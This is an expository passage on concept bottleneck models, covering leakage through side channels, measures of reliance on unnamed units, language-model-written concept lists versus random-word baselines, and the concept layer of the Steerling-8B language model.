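Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts from three artificial datasets, one of which works like the coin game. Label predictors trained on the true concepts were 100% accurate with the full lists, but only 79%, 75% and 66% accurate with the shortened ones. Bottleneck models with soft scores and a heavy penalty on concept errors had similar accuracy with the shortened lists, at 80%, 68% and 68%. Shortening the list increased leakage in eight of nine combinations of dataset and penalty.

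The bird experiments show the same contrast between models that can pass information around the concepts and models that can't. In *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues trained several designs on random fractions of the 112 attributes. Plain bottlenecks lost accuracy as attributes were removed, while two designs with side channels lost very little. With only 28 attributes, these two still identified about 77% of the birds. Espinosa Zarlenga found in 2026 that the models that limited leakage lost the most accuracy when concepts were missing. A bottleneck with independently trained parts and 22 attributes got 47.6% of the species right. Koh and colleagues' model of that type got 76% with all 112, although it used a different image network.

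Faces are a harder case because the concept set is deliberately incomplete. The 2022 experiment combined eight yes-or-no attributes of celebrity photographs into 256 classes but provided concept labels for only six of the attributes. Someone who knew all six would still have to choose among four classes. Accuracy was 24.2% for a bottleneck with rounded scores, 25.1% with soft scores and 26.8% for an opaque network. The two designs with side channels reached 30.2% and 30.6%. The opaque network learned from the classes alone, so the extra concept labels may explain why these two designs beat it.

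### Why rounded scores lose accuracy

Rounding each score to present or absent prevents the leakage that would make up for missing concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that rounding can also lower accuracy when no concept is missing. Their hard model turns the detector's probabilities into many random yes-or-no lists, predicts a label from each list and averages the predictions. Suppose a wing is either black or brown, and the detector gives each colour a probability of 50%. If the model draws the two answers independently, half of the lists describe a wing that is both colours or neither. A soft model passes the two probabilities to its label predictor, which can learn what that combination means.

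Their remedy is to predict the concepts in sequence, each from the image and the answers so far. Once a list contains "black", the probability of "brown" drops to almost nothing. On the birds, with all 112 attributes, they found:

| Model | All 112 attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, parts trained independently | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft scores, parts trained jointly (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
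| Hard scores | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard scores, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Predicting in sequence cuts the hard model's deficit from 3.2 points to 1.0. Sequential prediction may not explain all of this, since the hard models had a more flexible label predictor than the soft ones and trained for at least twice as many passes through the data. The two percentages in the last row are also nearly equal, as they would be if the detector recognised the species and then filled in that species' list. But the method also helped on hospital records, where the concepts are findings such as "severe fever" and the label is a warning score. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 48.5%, slightly above every soft model.

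For concept lists with real gaps, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, using 100 of them for the birds. With these units, the hard model matched the jointly trained soft model no matter how many concepts they withheld. When they switched the units off, by having a small network estimate the units' likely values from the named concepts, accuracy fell to that of a hard model without a side channel. They conclude that the units carry the same information that the soft model leaks.

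They also proposed a completeness score, the information that the concepts carry about the label divided by the information that the concepts and the image carry together:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) / *I*(*Y*; *C*, *X*).

In the coin game, C1 and C2 together carry half a bit of information about the label and all three coins carry one bit, so the score is 0.5. On the bird data, the score reached 1 before all the attributes had been included. The remaining attributes still helped a predictor that received their true values, but they described things the photograph didn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly, so an opaque network couldn't have used them either.

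### Extra units, residual connections and vectors

The simplest side channel is a set of extra units whose values training never ties to a concept. The label predictor receives these values along with the concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues described this design, now called a hybrid bottleneck. A residual connection instead computes a correction from the image and adds it to the concept-based prediction. If the concepts give a crow 2.0 points and a raven 1.5, and the correction adds 0.8 for the raven, the raven's total rises to 2.3 and the model predicts "raven".

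A concept embedding model, the CEM of the bird audit, hides the side channel inside the concepts. For each concept, it computes two vectors from the image, *v*⁺ for "present" and *v*⁻ for "absent", and a probability *p* that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

*v* = *p*·*v*⁺ + (1 − *p*)·*v*⁻.

In the bird models, each vector has 16 numbers, so the label predictor receives 448 numbers for 28 concepts, compared with 28 from a plain bottleneck. Because both vectors depend on the photograph, they can carry far more information than whether the concept is present.

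With the full list of attributes, the CEM identified the species correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 73.4% for an opaque network without concept labels. With 28 attributes it got 76.8%, so withholding three quarters of the list lowered its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The hybrid bottleneck did about as well with 28, at 77.2%.

When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the hybrid's accuracy barely changed, while the CEM's improved a great deal. Nothing in the hybrid's training had forced its label predictor to use the named scores if the unnamed units already contained the same information. In the CEM, correcting a concept sets *p* to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors and leaves the other information from the image in place. The researchers had also trained the CEM for such corrections by replacing a random quarter of the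 probabilities with true values.

A CEM tolerates a few wrong corrections, and they suggest that this is because the wrong vector still carries information about the label. This helps users who make mistakes, but it also means that the vector for "white wings" encodes more than wing colour. In another test, they used the vectors for the 28 attributes to predict the 84 withheld ones and were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the hybrid. They treat this as evidence of the CEM's interpretability. By Parisini and colleagues' definition, it looks more like leakage between concepts. Because the attribute labels are assigned per species, any representation that identifies the species would also predict the withheld attributes well.

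### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper argues that designers should control leakage instead of eliminating it. The paper calls leakage benign if the bottleneck can be split into a named part that corrections change and a residual part *R* that meets two conditions.

The first is sufficiency. The residual must supply what the concepts leave out:

*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*).

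The second is localization. The information that a concept adds about the label must sit in the part that a correction changes:

*I*(*Y*; *N*ᵢ | rest of the bottleneck) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | other concepts),

where *N*ᵢ is the named part for concept *i* and *C*ᵢ is its true value.

Suppose the coin game's bottleneck contains C1, C2 and one unnamed unit. If the unit carries the missing coin S, it supplies the missing half bit, and a user who corrects C1 changes the answer whenever C1 matters. If the unit carries the finished label instead, it also supplies the half bit, but the label predictor can copy it and ignore C1 and C2. Localization is meant to exclude this second case, and it does, because C1 should add 0.31 bits to what C2 reveals but adds nothing once the label is in the bottleneck. However, the formula is too strict if read literally. When the unit carries S, C1 adds 0.5 bits because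 it is more informative once S is known, so "at least" would fit the purpose better than "approximately equal".

To encourage benign leakage, the method adds a term to the training loss. For each photograph, the model predicts the label once from its own concept scores and once with every concept replaced by its true value, and training penalises both errors. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising the second error yields sufficiency if corrections are already localized and the label predictor is flexible enough. The proof assumes localization rather than establishing it, and the coin game shows that the loss alone doesn't guarantee it, because a unit that carries the finished label also brings the second error to zero.

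He hypothesizes that localization occurs because networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions. If the label predictor receives the true values of C1 and C2 during training, the network only has to learn S, which should be easier than computing the whole label and storing it elsewhere. One of his experiments supports this. He took an otherwise opaque network, picked 22 of its internal units and overwrote them with true concept values during the second prediction, without ever training them to detect concepts. The network became responsive to corrections, and the units came to track their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

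The main test used 22 of the 112 bird attributes and a hybrid bottleneck with 500 unnamed units:

| | Independent bottleneck | Hybrid with the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species right | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

Corrections also raised the hybrid's accuracy, which they had failed to do without the added loss. (The per-species labels probably flatter all such corrections on birds.)

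Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the two models use the concepts in the same way. Both label predictors are linear, so for each species he listed the five units with the largest weights. On average the hybrid shared 4.31 of its five with the independent bottleneck, although its five came from 522 units. Two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting weights shared 4.45. A hybrid trained without the added loss shared 2.01. He asks why anyone who accepts the independent bottleneck as interpretable should reject the hybrid.

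The five largest weights may not decide the prediction. For example, five concepts with a weight of 1 each can add at most 5 points to a species' score, while 500 unnamed units, each with a weight of 0.05 and an activation of 1, add 25. The accuracy figures show that the unnamed units matter a lot. For at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid predicts the right species and the independent bottleneck doesn't, though the two models predict the concepts about equally well.

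The added loss doesn't fix every design. If a correction overwrites the number that carries the leaked information, that information is lost. On an animal dataset with 9 of its 85 concepts, a plain jointly trained bottleneck with the added loss was initially more accurate than the independent one, but its accuracy fell as its concepts were corrected. On a dataset of scenes with 717 classes and about 20 photographs of each, a random 75% of the unnamed units were switched off during training to make the side channel less likely to memorise examples.

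### What the critics say is lost

Parisini and colleagues argue that CEMs are not interpretable. If a concept's vectors represented only whether the concept is present, they would form two clusters, but in every CEM the researchers trained, the vectors also grouped by label. Putting more weight on concept accuracy made each vector more informative about its own concept but also about the other concepts, even in datasets where the true concepts were almost unrelated. They consider the resulting model effectively a black box and warn that any model with a side channel can become one by relying on that channel too much. If even a flexible predictor can't reach acceptable accuracy from the true concepts, and no further concepts are available, they advise developers to conclude that the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model.

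Almudévar and colleagues make the related objection that a user who reads the concept scores can no longer reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts, leaky or not. I think this reply fails to distinguish explaining the label from explaining the prediction.

A bottleneck that uses only C1 and C2 is wrong a quarter of the time, but a user can check that each answer follows from the two coins. Adding an unnamed unit that supplies S makes the answers correct, but the listed concepts don't explain those answers when C1 and C2 differ.

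He also argues that complaints about interpretability can't be tested until someone defines the word. For side channels, a testable definition does exist.

### Measuring reliance on the side channel

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) separates two properties that people often merge. The first is whether a person can follow the calculation that produces the label, as with a linear predictor or a short rule. The second is whether the calculation uses only inputs that have a human meaning. A linear predictor that puts all its weight on one unnamed unit has the first property but not the second.

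They measure the second property by running the model twice, once normally and once with the side channel fixed at a value that doesn't depend on the image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree. In the coin game, let the label predictor output 1 when C1, C2 and the unnamed unit add up to more than 1.5, or, if the unit carries the label, when the unit alone exceeds 0.5. Fixing the unit at its average of 0.5 gives:

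| Unnamed unit carries | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with the unit fixed | Independence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no unit) | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| The missing coin S | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| The finished label | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The score ranks the three models sensibly, but it is too high. C1 and C2 determine the label only half the time, yet the model with S scores 75% because the two predictions sometimes agree by chance. If 90% of the labels were the same, even a model that ignored its concepts could score about 90%.

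Debot and Marra also turned the measure into a training penalty on the difference between the two predictions. They rounded the concept scores and kept the label error from altering the detectors, so that unnamed information could pass only through the side channel. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on this channel, even when the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them. On celebrity faces, the penalty shifted the emphasis in the best linear model's weights for predicting "young" from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. The model's accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, so much of the original reliance on the side channel had added almost no accuracy.

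Their second task was to add two handwritten digits, with the identity of each digit as the concepts. These concepts fully determine the sum, and models with flexible label predictors learned not to use the side channel. Models with linear predictors could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, because a weighted sum of the concepts can't express the task. They used the unnamed units to store combinations of concepts, as a linear predictor would have to do in the exclusive-or game. A model that used rules from a decision tree achieved nearly perfect accuracy and independence, so the task required a better readable predictor, not unnamed information.

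In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) address a narrower fault, that a residual often duplicates information already in the concepts. They train the model to minimise the mutual information between the residual and the concepts. In the coin game, a unit carrying the finished label shares half a bit of information with C1 and C2, while a unit carrying S shares none, so this penalty favours S. On faces, everyday objects, animals, birds and knee X-rays, they found substantial duplication in standard residual models. Reducing it made the models rely more on their concepts and respond better to corrections, without lowering predictive performance.

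Debot and Marra argued against an earlier version of this approach, saying that removing duplication doesn't stop a model from relying on its side channel. The coin game supports this, since a unit that carries only S still decides the answer whenever C1 and C2 differ. They add that the separation can hurt. In some models the side channel chooses which readable rule to apply. If the concepts contain everything relevant and the side channel is barred from containing anything related to them, that choice becomes random.

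### Whether the cost disappears or moves

When a concept the task needs is missing, adding a side channel makes the model more accurate but less explainable. The 22-attribute hybrid gained about 26 points over the independent bottleneck by using information that its user can't read. If the concepts were already sufficient, or the side channel mostly repeated them, designers can make the model rely much less on the side channel with little or no loss of accuracy.

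How much the move matters depends on what the user wants from the concepts. A radiologist who wants to correct a finding and get a more accurate grade can still do so if training keeps the label predictor responsive to corrections. A court that has to give reasons for a decision is worse off, because the reasons may lie in the unnamed units. Debot and Marra's comparison could help if a developer ran it on each case and showed the user both predictions. If the predictions differed, the user would know that unnamed information had changed the answer, although matching predictions wouldn't prove that the concepts were enough.

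## Concepts written by language models for large image collections

Side channels make up for a concept list that is too short. Designers could write a longer list, but labelling the pictures by hand is expensive. ImageNet, the standard large collection for testing image recognition, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so marking 4,500 concepts on each photograph would take almost six billion judgements. Since 2022, researchers have avoided this work by using a language model to write the concepts and another model to score each picture for them. The resulting networks are often only a few percentage points less accurate than opaque ones. But networks whose "concepts" are random words can be nearly as accurate, so a small loss of accuracy may not mean that the concepts explain the decisions.

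### From class names to concept scores

The method relies on image-text models such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into vectors of the same length, and its training pushes the vectors of a picture and its caption close together. To score a picture for "whisker pads" without labeling any pictures for that concept, one multiplies the picture's vector and the phrase's vector entry by entry and adds up the products, as *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes.

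Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced the post-hoc concept bottleneck model in 2022. It is called post-hoc because they added the concept layer to a frozen network that was already trained, but the new model does decide through its concepts. The concepts came from example pictures or from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write the list of concepts instead, and used CLIP's scores to train a concept layer for any image network. They called the result a label-free concept bottleneck model because it needs no concept labels, though it still needs class labels.

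*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) sets out the usual steps:

1. Ask a language model for the features that help to recognise each class.
2. Delete phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name, nearly the same as another phrase, or a poor match for every picture.
3. Score every picture for the remaining concepts.
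4. Train a linear layer to predict the class from the scores, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used a similar procedure on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The language model produced about 26 concepts per class, and the filters kept about 17.

The filters remove "cat" from the concepts used to identify a cat, but they let through some odd ones. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" in lists for photographs of skin lesions. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), the leading concepts for a Tibetan terrier include a dark brown creature with black and white stripes.

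### How much accuracy these models lose

The natural baseline for the bottleneck model is a linear probe trained directly on the image network's features, because the main difference is that the probe skips the concepts. On ImageNet, the original label-free model classified 71.95% of images correctly, compared with about 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, got closer. They trained a small network to translate an existing classifier's features into the vector space of a text model, which lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on average over 40 classifiers. They then scored each picture for 20,000 common English words. For each class they removed its name, its synonyms and broader categories, such as "fish" for a tiger shark. The ImageNet results include:

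| Image network | Original accuracy | Accuracy through the words | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.9% | 2.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 79.3% | 1.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.5% | 86.4% | 1.1 |

The accuracy loss shrinks here as the networks get better, contrary to the idea that interpretability reduces accuracy more in more capable models. But the networks also differ in design and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

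Other datasets give a much wider range. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) compares several methods with a linear probe:

| Dataset | Linear probe | Label-free model | PS-CBM, a later method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 99.4% | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| Food | 93.1% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Bird photographs | 84.4% | 76.1% | 82.0% |
| Monuments | 88.2% | 72.6% | 83.9% |
| Artificial birds | 78.8% | 19.8% | 80.4% |

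On the artificial birds, the label-free model loses 59 points and PS-CBM gains 1.6, so the change in accuracy depends on the design as well as the task.

### Why random words can work

In many of these models, both the concept scores and the label predictor are linear, and some simple algebra then shows that the concepts may not restrict the model at all. Let *z* be the image's feature vector, with *d* numbers. Let *A* be a matrix with one row per concept, each row being that phrase's vector. The concept scores are *Az*. The label predictor multiplies them by a matrix of weights *W*, so the class scores are

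*WAz*.

A linear probe computes *Vz* instead, with its own weights *V*. Suppose that *A* has *d* independent rows, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The scores *Az* then determine *z* completely, and there is a matrix *A*⁺ that recovers it, so that *A*⁺*Az* = *z*. If the label predictor uses the weights *W* = *VA*⁺, then

*WAz* = *VA*⁺*Az* = *Vz*.

The bottleneck model now makes exactly the same predictions as the probe, whatever the phrases mean, as long as there are at least as many independent phrases as feature dimensions.

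For example, let *z* consist of two numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂. Suppose the score for "jurisprudence" is *z*₁ + *z*₂ and the score for "fifth" is *z*₁ − *z*₂. If the probe recognises cats by the size of 3*z*₁ + *z*₂, the label predictor can compute the same number by doubling the "jurisprudence" score and adding the "fifth" score. Its explanation for the label "cat" would then give the most weight to "jurisprudence".

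Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). It can occur even when the phrase vectors stay fixed, because the label predictor alone can undo the concept layer. The leakage on the bird benchmark, by contrast, occurred because training the detectors put information about the species into their scores.

Fewer than *d* phrases may be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues prove in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that if the features all lie in a flat subspace of *m* dimensions, *m* random directions are enough to recover them exactly. Real features don't lie exactly in such a subspace, but there is evidence that they concentrate near surfaces with far fewer than *d* dimensions.

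The algebra also affects how to interpret the ImageNet results of Sammani and colleagues, who don't train *W* but set each weight to the similarity between a word and a class name. Their class scores are *UC*ᵀ*Cz*, where the rows of *C* are the word vectors and the rows of *U* are the class-name vectors. If *C*ᵀ*C* were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the scores would be *Uz*, the same as those of the classifier without the words. Sammani and colleagues count this as an advantage, because their model preserves the original classifier's reasoning. But it also means that the small loss of accuracy shows only that the 20,000 words barely disturb the classifier, not that the classifier relies on them.

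### Tests with meaningless lists

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) compared concepts written by a language model with phrases drawn at random from a dictionary. The image features had 512 dimensions and every list had fewer than 512 entries, so random phrases aren't mathematically guaranteed to match the probe.

| Dataset | Length of list | Random phrases | Language model's concepts | Linear probe |
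|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| Human actions | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| Bird photographs | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |

Relevant concepts improve on random phrases by only 1.1 points on TinyImageNet but by 12.9 points on birds, so their meaning matters more for birds. The remaining gap to the probe is 3.7 to 10.4 points, and some of it probably comes from the length of the lists rather than their content. On CIFAR-10, the model with random phrases approached the probe's accuracy as the list grew towards 512 phrases.

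Tapli and colleagues used strings of random letters as concepts and, separately, words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their linear bottleneck models exceeded 85% accuracy with either list, compared with 91.3% for a linear probe. Schmalwasser and colleagues used random directions in the feature space instead of words. On CIFAR-100, models with concepts from ConceptNet, GPT-3 or a collection of labelled pictures did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions.

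These tests change how to interpret the accuracy cost of these models. With a long list of concepts and an unrestricted linear layer, the cost should be close to zero even if the concepts don't contain enough information to predict the label. A fairer measure of what the concepts contribute is how much more accurate the model is than one that uses a random list of the same length.

### Limiting the concepts behind each decision

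One answer is to let each decision use only a few concepts. If a class may use only five concepts, its weights on the image features must be a combination of five rows of *A*. Five random directions out of 512 are unlikely to combine into one that picks out cats, while the directions for whiskers, fur and pointed ears might. The limit also keeps the explanation short enough for readers to follow.

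*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* measures this with the number of contributing concepts. For each picture and class, one multiplies every concept's score by its weight, ignores the signs, and counts how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the products are 4.0, 3.0, 2.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the count is three. The counts are then averaged over all pictures and classes. Engineers can lower this average by penalising the weights more heavily.

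The same work also proposes a different source of concepts. Its mechanistic model takes them from the opaque network itself, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the features from a few active units at a time. GPT-4.1 looks at pictures that do and don't activate a unit and gives the unit a name. It then marks whether the named concept is present in about 1,000 pictures, and these marks train the concept detector. The table compares the mechanistic model with a label-free one:

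| Dataset | Model | Five concepts | Average over limits from 5 to 30 | Opaque network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | label-free | 62.2% | 69.1% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet | mechanistic | 72.2% | 73.6% | 76.2% |
| Bird photographs | label-free | 58.1% | 71.1% | 76.7% |
| Bird photographs | mechanistic | 73.7% | 74.2% | 76.7% |
| Skin lesions | label-free | 61.4% | 67.6% | 79.4% |
| Skin lesions | mechanistic | 72.8% | 75.5% | 79.4% |

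Accuracy rises with the limit in every row. On ImageNet with five concepts, the label-free model trails the opaque network by 14 points, while the mechanistic model trails it by 4, so the choice of concepts caused much of the label-free model's loss. Accuracy also depends on how well the concepts are named and marked. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, ImageNet accuracy with five concepts fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. The open model tended to give many units similar, generic names, which left fewer distinct concepts. GPT-4.1's marking is also imperfect. It agreed with the crowdworkers' bird labels 69% of the time when shown 25 pictures at once and 74% when shown them one at a time, though those labels are themselves noisy.

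The comparison excludes the original version of VLG-CBM, a strong rival. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes, uses an object detector to look for the concept only in pictures of those classes, and marks it as absent in all other training pictures. If a concept belongs to a single class, learning to detect it is almost the same as learning to detect the class. With random concept names such as "bird pizza", VLG-CBM matched the opaque network on birds while using about 1.5 concepts per decision. Limiting the number of concepts can't prevent this, because a single concept can be enough to identify a class. When the detector looked for every concept in every picture, accuracy dropped substantially and again rose as the limit increased. This corrected version reached 69.1% accuracy on birds with five concepts.

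Limiting the number of concepts per decision doesn't fully solve the problem for the mechanistic model either. In bird classification, real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words when each decision used three to five, but about the same accuracy when each used ten or more.

Wang and Paschke restrict the concepts in another way, by arranging the classes in a tree. The model first classifies a picture of a cat as "animal" rather than "vehicle", then uses only concepts about animals in the branches below. The flat model had used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to classify a cat. On CIFAR-10, the tree got 91.6% with relevant concepts and 76.5% with random phrases, a gap of 15.1 points compared with 1.7 for the flat model. With relevant concepts, the tree is no less accurate than the flat model, but it is still 3 points below the linear probe. It can also rely on things that aren't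 in the picture, such as "orange streaks" on a belted kingfisher.

Short explanations may not always reduce accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026), which also takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, reports matching its opaque teacher's accuracy on six datasets. On five of them, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the same autoencoder's units.

### Breaking the linear chain

Tapli and colleagues offer a set of remedies called CBM-Suite. It begins by checking, before any training, whether a concept list suits the pictures. For each picture they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them into shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₀₀ that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

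*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₀₀ ln *p*₁₀₀).

If all 100 concepts match equally well, *H* is ln 100, or about 4.61. If a few stand out, it is lower, which they take as a sign of a suitable list. They tried this with CLIP and with SAIL, another image-text model:

| Concept list | ImageNet100, SAIL | Birds, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | Birds, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.66 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.46 |
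| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.48 | 4.42 |
| Random letters | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.56 | 4.54 |

The relevant lists score better on the measure when it is used with SAIL. With CLIP, GPT-3's concepts and the Roman law list score about the same on ImageNet100, and Roman law scores better as a vocabulary for birds than the birds' own attributes. Tapli and colleagues say that developers must judge a list separately for each image-text model, but given these results, the measure seems hardly usable with CLIP.

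Their next remedy is to compute the concept scores with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The whole model then no longer reduces to one matrix, the product *WA*, applied to *z*. Replacing GPT-3's concepts with random letters lowered this model's accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points but hardly changed the linear model's accuracy.

This is an improvement, but the loophole remains one layer further in. The concept scores are still a linear function of the ReLU's outputs, so the label predictor can combine those outputs without regard to the concepts' names. The outputs now come from a layer trained only to predict concept scores, and a layer trained to predict the scores of random letters is less useful for recognising objects. Still, a fall of 25 points from about 85% leaves roughly 60% accuracy on 100 classes, where guessing gets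 1%.

The ReLU also costs accuracy, so Tapli and colleagues add a teacher. They train the label predictor to imitate the outputs of a linear probe as well as the correct labels. On ImageNet100, where the probe itself scores 91.3%, they found:

| Concept layer | Without teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| With ReLU | 82.3% | 85.6% |

The ReLU lowers accuracy by 5.7 points, and the teacher recovers 3.3 of them. On Places365, a collection of scene images, the model with both the ReLU and the teacher reaches 35.4%, which is 11.9 points below the probe's 47.3%.

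Other combinations of networks are much more accurate. One combines Perception Encoder, a stronger image network, with concept scores from the image-text model SigLIP. Its accuracy on ImageNet100 is 96.1%, 0.4 points below the probe. But the test with random letters used SAIL, so it doesn't show how much the concepts contribute to this model's accuracy. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with a teacher still need to be checked for leakage.

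### Accurate labels from wrong concepts

None of these tests checks whether a concept the model reports is really in the picture. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, made this check for the 312 bird attributes, using the crowdworkers' answers for each photograph as the truth. CLIP detected the attributes little better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.54. Detectors trained on the crowdworkers' answers reached 0.88.

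They built bottleneck models on both kinds of score and trained each to select a few concepts per picture. They then combined three properties into a single measure, Clarity:

Clarity = 3 / (1/*S* + 1/*P* + 1/*A*),

where *S* is the share of concepts left unused, *P* is the share of used concepts that are truly present, and *A* is the accuracy on the label. This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of the three is low. With one method of selecting concepts, the results were:

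| Source of concept scores | Species accuracy | Used concepts truly present | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.7% | 19.6% | 0.40 |
| Detectors trained on human labels | 69.6% | 52.7% | 0.69 |

The two models are equally accurate, but four fifths of the concepts in the CLIP model's explanations are wrong. In the two example photographs, only 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes are present, so attributes chosen at random would be right about 10% of the time. With another selection method, the CLIP model was 3 points more accurate than the model with trained detectors, but even less of its explanation was true.

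The label-free and post-hoc designs did no better, as 17% and 11% of the concepts they used were present. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because Panousis and Marcos replaced the designs' large vocabularies with the bird attributes to have human labels to check against. The crowdworkers' mistakes also lower every model's score.

Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same weakness on artificial pictures, where the true concepts are known. Each picture shows one object with a certain shape, colour and texture, and belongs to one of 36 classes. They trained concept layers on labels from CLIP or from Grounding DINO, the object detector that VLG-CBM uses. With a trained label predictor, both models classified 99% to 100% of the pictures correctly. When the researchers replaced it with a label predictor that follows the correct rule for true concepts, accuracy fell to 54% with CLIP's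 labels and 4% with Grounding DINO's, where guessing gets about 3%. The trained label predictors had learned to use wrong concept scores.

Random mistakes in the labels do less harm than consistent ones. When Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped a random quarter of the true concept labels, the model still got 98% with the correct rule, because random mistakes average out in training. Image-text models make consistent mistakes, such as reporting a boat wherever there is water, and the concept layer learns them. Plain shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs that Grounding DINO was trained on, so its failure here is probably an extreme case.

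Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the concepts a model had used for a picture and asked whether the model had probably classified it correctly. Across a small number of models, people's average trust in a model correlated at 0.97 with Clarity and at 0.94 with the share of used concepts that were present. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.47, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few models. The study measured how much people trusted each model rather than how often their judgements were right, so it doesn't show that true concepts help people catch a model's mistakes.

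## Steerling-8B: a language model with a concept layer

A concept layer needs a much longer list of concepts in a language model than in an image classifier. The classifier picks one label from a few hundred or thousand, while the language model picks every word from a vocabulary of about 100,000 and has to write about any subject. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, is a language model with a concept layer and about 8 billion weights. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

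In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Guide Labs' chief executive, Adebayo (2024), says the company offers AI that people can audit and steer, so it has a commercial interest in finding that interpretability sacrifices little, if any, accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from the company's own technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), in which it is unusually open about what went wrong.

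### From hidden state to word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text, its layers compute a hidden state *h*, which in Steerling is a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the context. The output layer has a vector *W* for each token. It multiplies *h* and *W* entry by entry and adds up the products to get the token's score, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in missing tokens and can fill in up to 64 at a time.

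Guide Labs put a concept layer between the hidden state and the output layer. It splits the hidden state into three parts:

*h* = *n* + *u* + *r*.

- The named part *n* comes from 33,732 concepts with human names. Each has a learned vector, which the model multiplies by a score between 0 and 1 before adding them all up.
- The unnamed part *u* works the same way, with 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels.
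- The residual *r* is whatever remains, *h* − *n* − *u*.

Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, every logit splits the same way, into *n*·*W* + *u*·*W* + *r*·*W*. A user can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept added to a word's logit. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token, to keep the explanations short. When a user asked the model whether to put all their savings into one stock, the largest contributions to one passage of the answer came from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

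The concept names come from other language models. One read 44 million short passages and wrote about 500 million tags. Guide Labs grouped the tags into concepts and trained a smaller model to mark those concepts in 11 billion passages. To check the names, Guide Labs showed annotators only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of the lists and called 17% incoherent. For a subset of the lists, they rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 3.50 for names written by other people. The names describe the word lists well, but this study didn't test whether the model's scores track the concepts.

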